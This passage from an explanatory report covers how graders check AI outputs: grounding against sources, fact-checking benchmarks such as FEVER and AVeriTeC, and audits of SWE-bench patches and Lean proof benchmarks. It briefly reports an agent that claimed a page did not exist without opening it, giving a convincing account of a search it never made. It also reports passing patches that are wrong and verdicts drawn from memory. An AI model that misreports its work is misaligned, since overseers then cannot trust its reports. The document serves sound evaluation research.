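In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a news article refers to a football club as "United" and the statement being checked calls it the "Red Devils". A model marked the statement as supported, using outside knowledge that both names refer to Manchester United. The researchers classed the case as ambiguous because a person who didn't know the nickname might disagree. About a fifth of their ambiguous cases depended on outside knowledge, such as the fact that H₂O means water.

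Graders need some background knowledge to read any document. A workable rule is to allow the meanings of words, common names and simple arithmetic, but no outside facts about the people or events in the document. The rule also has to apply when the source is wrong. A grader that knew about the shop's new £5 price should still label "£4" as supported, and could report the price change separately. FACTS Grounding has a similar rule for the models it tests, which must not use outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document.

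Requiring a quotation for every "supported" label makes gap-filling easier to catch. Qi and colleagues use a program that accepts a judge's quotation if at least 80% of the words match the source. This check detects invented quotations, but not real ones that are irrelevant, like the passage about a prank website that one model used to refute a claim about veganism.

A builder can also test for gap-filling by changing a well-known fact in a copy of the source. If the altered document gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90°C, a grader that still labels "100°C" as supported is relying on memory. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) ran a similar test on question-answering models, keeping each question the same while removing its evidence or adding a contradiction. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the three models tested, still answered 5% of the questions whose evidence was contradictory, which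 is about two cases because the test had only 40 sets of questions.

### Answers that rest on unopened evidence

An agent that never opened the delivery page might tell a customer that orders leave the same day. If the page says so too, the claim would pass a grounding check, because the check only compares the text with the page. The grader needs the log to find out what the agent looked at.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes scoring the agent's log separately from its answer. Before the test, someone specifies which records the agent may use and where it has to look. A program then checks the log against those rules. For example, an agent that says a report doesn't exist must have searched the places where the company keeps such reports.

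In Flynt's main case study, an agent working for a simulated company had to find out whether a wiki page had been created on a particular day. It replied that the page didn't exist and gave a fluent explanation, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, saw only the question and the reply, and scored it 0.90 and 0.85. One praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date. Flynt's program gave the answer 0 and the search 0.27.

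The case supports a narrower conclusion than Flynt draws. GroundEval is meant to catch answers that are right but rest on the wrong evidence, yet in all three case studies the answer was wrong. The case studies do illustrate that a judge given only the reply can't tell a thorough search from a convincing description of one, even when the reply is correct. But Flynt reports no test of a judge that could read the log, so they don't show that a fixed program is better than a model given the same evidence. They also can't show how common the problem is, because they come from one agent answering 96 questions about one invented company.

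A log also may not show whether the agent used the delivery page. If a developer had pasted the page into the agent's instructions, the agent could have read it without any search appearing in the log. And an agent that did open the page may still have answered from memory.

### Wording the report

A grader's report should describe how each claim relates to the source, and should name the source and its date. Words such as "true", "accurate", "false" and "fabricated" make claims about the world or the writer that a grounding check can't support. For the chatbot's reply, suitable wording would be:

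| Finding | Wording |
|---|---|
| Supported | "The delivery page also gives the price as £4." |
| Contradicted | "The reply gives the threshold for free delivery as £40, but the delivery page gives £50." |
| Not addressed | "The delivery page has no information about tracking." |
| Half covered | "The delivery page confirms same-day dispatch but has no information about arrival times." |
| No record of use | "The log contains no record of the agent opening the delivery page." |

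The overall result could then read: "Of the five claims in this reply, two agree with the delivery page as of 3 December, one contradicts it and two concern things it doesn't cover. We have not checked whether the page itself is correct."

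## Fact-checking claims against a fixed collection of evidence

A grounding check compares a text with one source, whether or not the source is right. Fact-checking is harder because the system must judge whether a claim about the world is true, often using only a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, a set of scientific abstracts or stored web pages. The system searches the collection, then a model reads the claim alongside a few passages and returns a verdict. The verdict can be wrong because the collection lacks the needed evidence, the search missed it or the model misread the passages, and each problem needs a different fix.

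### FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC

Much of the research uses *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims about facts in Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping a name. Annotators who hadn't seen the original sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. "Not enough info" meant that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim.

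One of their examples is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, which suggests the claim is false, but people can have two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore advised annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. They also advised spending no more than two or three minutes on a claim, so the label sometimes means only that nobody found the evidence in that time. FEVER records no evidence for claims labelled "not enough info", so developers have to make some up for training, which causes problems that a later section covers.

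SciFact, from 2020, applies the same idea to scientific claims and research papers. Its false claims, like FEVER's, were written for the dataset.

AVeriTeC instead uses real claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated. Its labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", plus a fourth for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators turn each investigation into questions and answers and choose a verdict. A second annotator then chooses a verdict from the questions and answers alone, which tests whether the evidence is sufficient and not just on topic. If the two verdicts differ, another pair of annotators tries, and if their verdicts also differ, the claim is dropped.

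In an example of the fourth label, a speaker claimed in November 2020 that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Gross emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators labelled the evidence as conflicting.

### False claims that nothing contradicts

A collection can directly refute a claim only if it contains evidence incompatible with that claim. Such evidence is usually easy to find for claims written from Wikipedia. For instance, the fact that Kauai is in Hawaii refutes the claim that it is Fiji's largest island.

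Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that real misinformation often has no published counter-evidence. They discuss a rumour that producing covid-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Reliable sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to publish an article explaining that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers had to show that the rumour rested on a false assumption, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

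To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read 100 investigations of false or mostly false claims by PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking organisations. They set aside 25 that concerned things like scam websites and manipulated images. For the other 75, they recorded the main way in which the fact-checkers had refuted the claim:

| How the fact-checkers refuted it | Claims |
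|---|---|
| Showed that the claim's source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced the claim to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

Only 27% of the refutations used direct counter-evidence. Most of the others depended on knowing where the claim came from. For example, one false claim was that people in Holland were protesting against covid-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest doesn't contradict the claim by itself, because both protests could have happened. It refutes the claim only if the checker knows that the claim describes that protest.

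A system that searches using only the words of the claim can't establish that link. Glockner and colleagues call the problem circular, because the system would need to establish that the claim misdescribes the gas protest before it could use the report to show the claim is false. A person can avoid this problem by tracing the claim back to the original post.

The evidence also changes over time. Once PolitiFact publishes its article on the sharks, any collection that includes the article contains a plain refutation. A system tested on that collection may seem able to debunk misinformation when it is only repeating PolitiFact's conclusion, and it would struggle with a claim that nobody had investigated yet. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found none that paired real false claims with evidence that was both sufficient and free of such leaks. AVeriTeC, a later dataset, requires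 evidence from before the claim was made, which is meant to avoid both problems.

A "refuted" label can mean that the evidence contradicts the claim, that the claim came from a bad source, or that nobody found any support for it. Only direct contradiction shows that the claim is false, since even a satirical article can describe something that later happens. A grader should report which of the three it found. Finding no report in a large news archive is decent evidence against a mass killing of sharks, but almost none against a small local protest.

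A system that refutes whatever it can't support may score well, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look wrong. Fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were true or mostly true. The same system would wrongly refute many true claims in ordinary text.

### Low scores on the undecided labels

The second AVeriTeC shared task, a 2025 competition, measured how well systems handled each label. Seven teams built systems from open models. Each system had to run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The scoring was stricter than ordinary accuracy because a correct verdict earned credit only if a language model judged that the system had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence.

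The winning team scored 33%, compared with 63% for the winner of the first competition (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The drop doesn't mean that systems got worse, because the two competitions used different claims and different ways of matching evidence, and the first allowed large commercial models.

The seven teams in 2025 averaged scores of 0.28 on refuted claims and 0.22 on supported ones, but only 0.03 on claims with not enough evidence and 0.02 on those with conflicting evidence. No team scored above 0.1 on either of the last two labels, and four scored zero on both. A poor search lowers the score on every label, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

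Only 42 of the 1,000 test claims were labeled "not enough evidence" and 17 "conflicting", so a score of 0.06 on "conflicting" means one claim. A team that never used either label could lose at most 5.9 points, and some teams left them out. This made guessing sensible, as it is on an exam that never rewards a blank answer.

The organisers and teams also reviewed about 200 samples of the evidence that the systems had retrieved. Where the reviewers thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" 41% of the time, "supported" 30% and "not enough evidence" only 24%. These figures are rough because the sample was small, but the reviewers and the systems judged the same passages, so a failed search can't explain the disagreement.

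### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

Xu removed the search and gave judges the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected. Of the 285 test claims, 150 were labelled "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence" and 100 either "supported" or "refuted". The judges could return any of these four verdicts. Xu calls it a "cherry-pick override" when a judge chooses "supported" or "refuted" for a claim labelled "conflicting".

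A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, did this on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). One was the earlier claim that face masks cause hypoxia, which the panel called refuted. Another was the claim that US immigration rules let one person bring in dozens of relatives. According to the evidence, nobody can sponsor an aunt or cousin directly, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor siblings. The panel called this claim refuted too, with an average confidence of 0.91.

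Xu then tested four newer models as single judges. The table shows how often each one chose a side when the label was undecided:

| Judge | Conflicting claims | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

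The standard prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. It listed four situations that call for it, told the judge not to turn a mixed case into "refuted" and gave three examples, all conflicting. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the judges chose a side about twice as often on average. So a builder who wants a grader to use the "conflicting" verdict should define it carefully. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well without the examples, but the two open models needed them.

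Majority voting hid some of the conflict. In 13 of the 27 panel errors for which all the votes were available, one judge declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it. If the panel had returned "conflicting" whenever any judge did, the error rate would have fallen to 10%, but accuracy on the clear claims would have dropped from 78% to 67%.

A confidence threshold didn't solve the problem either, because the panel was almost as confident when it wrongly chose a side (0.90 on average) as when it correctly chose one (0.93). A threshold of 90%, like the delivery shop's, would still have accepted 16 of the 28 errors.

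The judges may have missed the conflict, so Xu asked each one in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quoted passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When these two judges had correctly chosen a side, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The test was unreliable for the other two judges, which often missed the conflict even in claims they had labelled conflicting.

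For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, then, about two thirds of the errors involved a conflict that the model could identify when asked directly. It may still have missed the conflict when it gave its verdict, because the question itself may have drawn attention to it.

Having the judge list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict reduced the errors of three judges. The benefit was small for GPT-5.6 Terra, because it chose a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more clear claims conflicting.

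All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which nobody has validated for the conflicting class. In a trial for a full review that never took place, Xu had two reviewers label 20 claims, and they agreed on only 10. One labeled three claims as conflicting and the other labeled two, with none in common. In a separate reading, nine of the 20 claims had no definite meaning to check, usually because they gave no time period or used a vague word such as "secure".

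So 18.7% is a rate of disagreement with the dataset, and some of the disagreements may be reasonable. Someone who takes "face masks cause hypoxia" to be about healthy people in ordinary masks could fairly call it refuted. Even when there is real evidence on both sides, one side's may be stronger. The effect of the prompt is a safer finding, because Xu used the same claims and labels for both prompts.

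A grader can often avoid the dispute by splitting the claim. It could report that the evidence refutes the mask claim for healthy people, with a qualification for lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. This is more useful than a single verdict of "refuted" or "conflicting".

### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

In the fixed-evidence study described earlier, Pavlíček and colleagues also gave judges the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims. The judges were right on this many claims of each kind:

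| Judge | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough evidence (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

Nemotron judged only 79 of the 300 claims to be supported or refuted, so it got most of the claims that the evidence could settle wrong, despite an excellent score on the "not enough evidence" claims. A score for recognising insufficient evidence means little without the score on claims where the evidence is sufficient.

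None of the four could handle conflicting evidence. Xu's single judges correctly answered "conflicting" on 37% to 72% of claims with such evidence. The detailed prompt may explain why they did better, but the models were also different.

Asking the 9-billion-parameter judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised the number of claims it judged correctly from 186 to 196. In a more elaborate procedure, two roles proposed quoted evidence, a third audited it, and a program derived the verdict. On its own, this procedure was right on only 164 claims, because it withheld a verdict on almost half. Using its verdict where it reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise gave 195 correct, about the same as with five votes.

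The program sometimes rejected valid comparisons. One claim said that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained three figures between 8% and 11%. The auditor agreed that these refuted the claim, but the program rejected the comparison because the claim didn't state a period.

When the researchers withheld the annotators' evidence, the two Qwen judges still chose a side on some claims, and most of those verdicts were right. Requiring quotations did little to prevent such verdicts. The smaller judge alone reached a verdict on 43 claims, and the procedure with an auditor, using the same model in every role, still reached one on 38 by quoting passages written for other claims.

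Always answering "refuted" would match only about a third of the labels in this sample, so the judges' success without the evidence was probably not just luck. The claims date from 2020 or earlier, so the judges may have relied on memory of published fact-checks from their training. The smaller judge gave the same verdict with and without the evidence in 33 of its 43 cases. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the judge used the evidence, and tests of a fact-checker should include a run without it.

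*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated the search from the judgement by following the evidence from the collection to the verdict. It used 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, with the 9-billion-parameter model as judge. In the first half of the study, the collections contained only evidence annotators had selected. A single search gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those it returned a wrong verdict even though the judge had the complete evidence.

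Many of the errors, 33 in all, were verdicts of "not enough information" on claims that had complete evidence and a "supported" or "refuted" label. In 18 of these cases, the judge had chosen a different verdict, but a program that checked its reply overruled it. One of the program's rules required an extra check on claims that report somebody's statement, which it detected from words such as "said" and "declared". It wrongly treated "states" as a verb in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states". Over the whole test, this rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

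In five other cases, the claim was false according to the judge's explanation, but the verdict field read "supported". The program detected the contradiction but could only change the verdict to "not enough information", even though the explanation contained the right answer.

The judge itself withheld a verdict in the remaining 15 cases, sometimes for good reasons. A film can be both science fiction and horror, but the annotators had taken a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction to refute the claim that it was a horror film. In four other cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge's stated reason was that the passages didn't cover the event itself. The annotators had counted the source as grounds for "refuted", as the fact-checkers in Glockner and colleagues' sample often did. The builder of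 a fact-checker has to decide which standard to apply and put it in the judge's instructions.

### Which failures more retrieval can repair

In the second half of the study, the system had to search 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, the full set of stored web pages for each claim. Accuracy with a single search fell sharply:

| Dataset | Selected evidence | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
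| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on the AVeriTeC claims.

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the whole loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". Correct verdicts on these fell from 49 with the small collections to 14 with the full Wikipedia. Worse search doesn't explain the loss, because the system was right on 101 of the 128 supported and refuted claims with either collection, even though it found the complete annotated evidence for fewer of them in the full Wikipedia. The small collections often had nothing on the subject of the "not enough information" claims, which made it easy to withhold a verdict. The full Wikipedia had related pages, and after reading them the judge usually ruled the claim supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, because the original annotators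 had worked quickly and the researchers didn't check whether the pages settled the claims.

On AVeriTeC, the search was a clear weakness. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the collection, and the search delivered all the cited pages for just six. Better retrieval could help, but searching more did not help much. An agent that planned its own searches made about eleven model calls per AVeriTeC claim instead of one and scored 6 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, which could also be due to chance. These results come from one small model, so a stronger agent might gain more.

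Whether more retrieval is worth trying depends on what went wrong:

| Failure | Can more retrieval repair it? | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed evidence in the collection | Yes | |
| The evidence exists but isn't in the collection | Only by adding sources | Withhold a verdict and name the gap |
| Nobody has published evidence against the claim | Not by searching for a contradiction | Trace the claim to its source and check the reasoning |
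| Good evidence supports both sides | Only if a newer or stronger source settles the matter | Split the claim or answer "conflicting" |
| The judge treats related passages as proof | No, and it may do so more often | Check sufficiency before asking for a verdict |
| The judge misreads the evidence or a program overrules it | No | Correct the judge's instructions or the program |

To find out which failure occurred, a builder needs to save the packet that the judge read, the judge's original verdict and any later change to it. A person can then check whether the packet settles the claim. If it does, the fault lies in the judge or the program that checks its reply. If it doesn't, the judge should have withheld a verdict, and the person can then check whether the missing evidence was in the collection.

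## What passing tests and accepted proofs show

Unlike a fact-checker who has exhausted a collection of evidence, a code grader can create more by running the program on another input, but it then has to know what the program should have returned.

Suppose the online shop charges £5 for delivery on the mainland, or nothing if the order is over £50, and always charges £12 for islands. A model writes this function:

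```python
def delivery_charge(order_total, destination):
    if order_total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The shop has three tests, and the function passes all of them:

| Order | Right charge | Function returns | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 to Leeds | £5 | £5 | Yes |
| £45 to York | £5 | £5 | Yes |
| £80 to Leeds | £0 | £0 | Yes |
| £50 to Leeds | £5 | £0 | No |
| £20 to Orkney | £12 | £5 | No |

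The function never uses the destination, so it undercharges every island customer. It also gives free delivery on orders of exactly £50, because the model wrote "at least" where the rule is "over".

A computer could run the function on a million more orders in seconds, but somebody would still have to work out the right charge for each one. Sometimes the rules don't settle it. If the shop had never decided whether large island orders get free delivery, nobody could write a test for them without asking the shop. Software engineers call the difficulty of working out the correct result the oracle problem.

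A tester can partly solve this by comparing the function with a program that people trust, such as the one the shop already uses. This needs no list of right answers, so the tester can try any number of orders. But when the two programs return different charges, somebody has to find out which is wrong, and if both have the same fault, the tester won't detect it.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

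The oracle problem affects SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers have already resolved. The AI system receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch.

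The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, which the AI system never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch has broken something else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets. Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after software engineers filtered out tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

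The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes. A different patch can go wrong somewhere the developers had no reason to test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests, so a plausible patch can still be incorrect.

One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. When a setting called "evaluate" was off, SymPy failed to create points with real coordinates and gave an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. The developers fixed the check for imaginary numbers. An AI tool's patch instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off. Both patches remove the false error and pass the tests, but the AI tool's patch also allows points with imaginary coordinates.

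### Passing patches that are wrong

Wang and colleagues examined the passing patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all of each project's tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed the full set of tests.

They then built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. PatchDiff showed that 29.6% of the AI tools' passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Most patches that behaved differently were therefore not clearly wrong, since an issue often leaves some behaviour unspecified. The researchers estimate that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect, which raised the tools' scores by about six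 percentage points.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the tests in two stages. In the first, a program finds the lines of code that the fix affects, and a model writes tests for any that no existing test runs. A test can run a line without detecting a wrong result, so in the second stage a model writes faulty versions of the developers' fix that still pass, then writes a test to catch each one.

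An initial batch of model-written tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Testing the uncovered lines raised this to 198, and the second stage, testing against the faulty versions, raised it to 251.

One task was to change how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, but the only test used the password "secret", which is text already. Twenty-five patches passed that test but failed a new one that used a password stored as a number.

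Across 30 leading AI systems, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. If those rejections were right and every other patch was correct, a patch that passed the original tests had about an 80% chance of being correct, close to the 83% in the invented delivery example. The top-ranked system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place, and the second-place system moved up to first.

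Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. The function that left out the islands would count as an incomplete fix.

A benchmark with harder tasks doesn't necessarily have better tests. The same method lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult successor.

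*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) audited a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the original tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, another model looked for a new test that the developers' fix would pass and the patch would fail. These tests overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, which left 58.2% of tasks counted as solved. The paper gives the overturned share of passing patches as 26.8%, but that figure is the percentage-point drop across all 500 tasks.

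This audit treats the developers' fix as right wherever a passing patch differs from it, so 31.5% isn't an error rate. If 28.6% of the differences were certain errors, as in the PatchDiff sample, about 9% of the passing patches would be certainly wrong. The true figure could be well above or below 9%, because the patches came from a stronger model and the two teams searched for differences in different ways.

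| Audit | Source of patches | Share of passing patches | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three AI tools | 29.6% | Behave differently from the developers' fix |
| Wang and colleagues, after inspection | The same tools | About 11% | Estimated to be incorrect |
| Yu and colleagues | 30 leading systems | 19.8% | Fail the strengthened tests |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | Fail a new test that the developers' fix passes |

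### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one issue was a request for Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to use type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately.

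In another 26 problems, the tests covered features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had various other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing. If the other 362 problems had no such flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

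A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. During the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On tasks like these, a pass may show mainly that the model saw the fix during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

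OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may contain unnoticed faults.

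The review found four main kinds of fault, which can push scores in opposite directions:

| Fault | Effect on the verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the task doesn't specify | Correct work fails | Loosen the tests |
| The description omits something that the tests require | Correct work fails | Add the requirement or remove the test |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Work that follows the description fails | Correct the description |
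| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes | Add tests |

The engineers chose the last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. A benchmark can contain all four faults at once, and their effects on the overall score may partly cancel out, so a score that looks reasonable doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right.

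Tests added to catch more wrong patches can also reject more correct ones. When Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand, they found that on 53 of the 500 tasks the tests required something specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they had left those tasks out instead, their tests would have rejected 1,683 patches rather than 2,184.

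Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both kinds of error in tests written by AI agents. They ran each agent's tests on a large collection of correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks, from which they had removed the easiest:

| Agent's model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
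| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at catching incorrect patches, but about half of the correct patches also failed them, so a failure alone is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Its tests both reproduced the original fault and classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the tasks, and no other agent did better.

Lu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, so some of these apparent errors may be faults in those tests. The issue in one task concerned a web server that couldn't start when an administrator listed several network addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted the addresses in any order and required an error message when the list was empty. The issue didn't specify either behaviour, so neither set of tests was clearly right.

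### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the issue. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

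That figure already allows for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. The researchers therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

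A maintainer may reject a correct patch. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models might do better.

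The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. This rate of unfair rejection is far lower than OpenAI's audit might suggest, probably because OpenAI had selected problems on which a model kept failing. OpenAI also counted tests that could reject a valid patch, whether or not they had done so.

A builder should decide which of these questions the grader is meant to answer. The maintainers' complaints about style don't matter if the shop only wants to know whether the delivery function charges the right amount, but they do if its engineers will have to maintain the function for years. Tests of the function's outputs can't show how easy it will be to maintain.

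### What a formal specification adds

A formal specification is a precise description of what a program must do for every permitted input. A program called a verifier can check a proof that the code meets the specification. (This is a narrower use of "verifier" than elsewhere.) Such a proof covers far more cases than any list of tests, but the hard part is then writing the specification.

Ma and colleagues had models write specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and check them against the developers' fixes. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib didn't extend an axis far enough to show a whole histogram. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point, and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program that always drew an enormous box would meet the specification.

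With these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the original tests on 95.1% of tasks, averaged over three verification systems, compared with 85.0% without the specifications. Part of the gain came from being told which functions to change, which alone raised the score to 88.2%.

When the model had to write its own specifications, it did no better than it did without any. In a separate test, where it had only the issue and the code, 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other models. The most common fault was incompleteness: 42.5% of the specifications covered only part of what the issue required. A patch can provably meet such a specification without fixing the issue.

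Ma and colleagues also tried structured descriptions in ordinary English. With these, the model passed the original tests on 97.8% of tasks, but on only 80.0% after the search for new tests. With formal specifications and proofs, the final figure was 94.2%. The researchers conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap that tests leave. The comparison isn't quite even, because patches based on the English descriptions failed if they differed from the developers' fix on any input the auditor could find, while those based on formal specifications had to satisfy only what the specification covered.

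The proofs also rely on two unproved assumptions. The first is that the translation of each patch into the verifier's language matches the Python code that runs. The second is that certain facts about the existing functions the patch calls are true. Ma and colleagues tested both assumptions extensively, using at least 100,000 generated inputs to compare each reference translation with the real code, but such tests can miss cases too.

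### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a statement and its proof can both be written in the same formal language, so no translated program is involved. Many mathematicians and AI developers use Lean, a formal language and proof checker. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows the rules. When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

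The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If the shop asked only for a proof that the delivery charge is never negative, the faulty function above would meet that requirement.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mismatches in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Across 13 released versions, their software produced 4,833 warnings and could certify 398 of them as real defects. The versions overlap, so these counts don't give the share of problems that are faulty.

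Some defects come from Lean's conventions. With natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. In another case, a problem's conditions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them, and a prover could solve the problem without doing the intended mathematics. An AI system called Aristotle once solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than he had intended, which nobody had noticed.

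Defects can also make a problem impossible to solve. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

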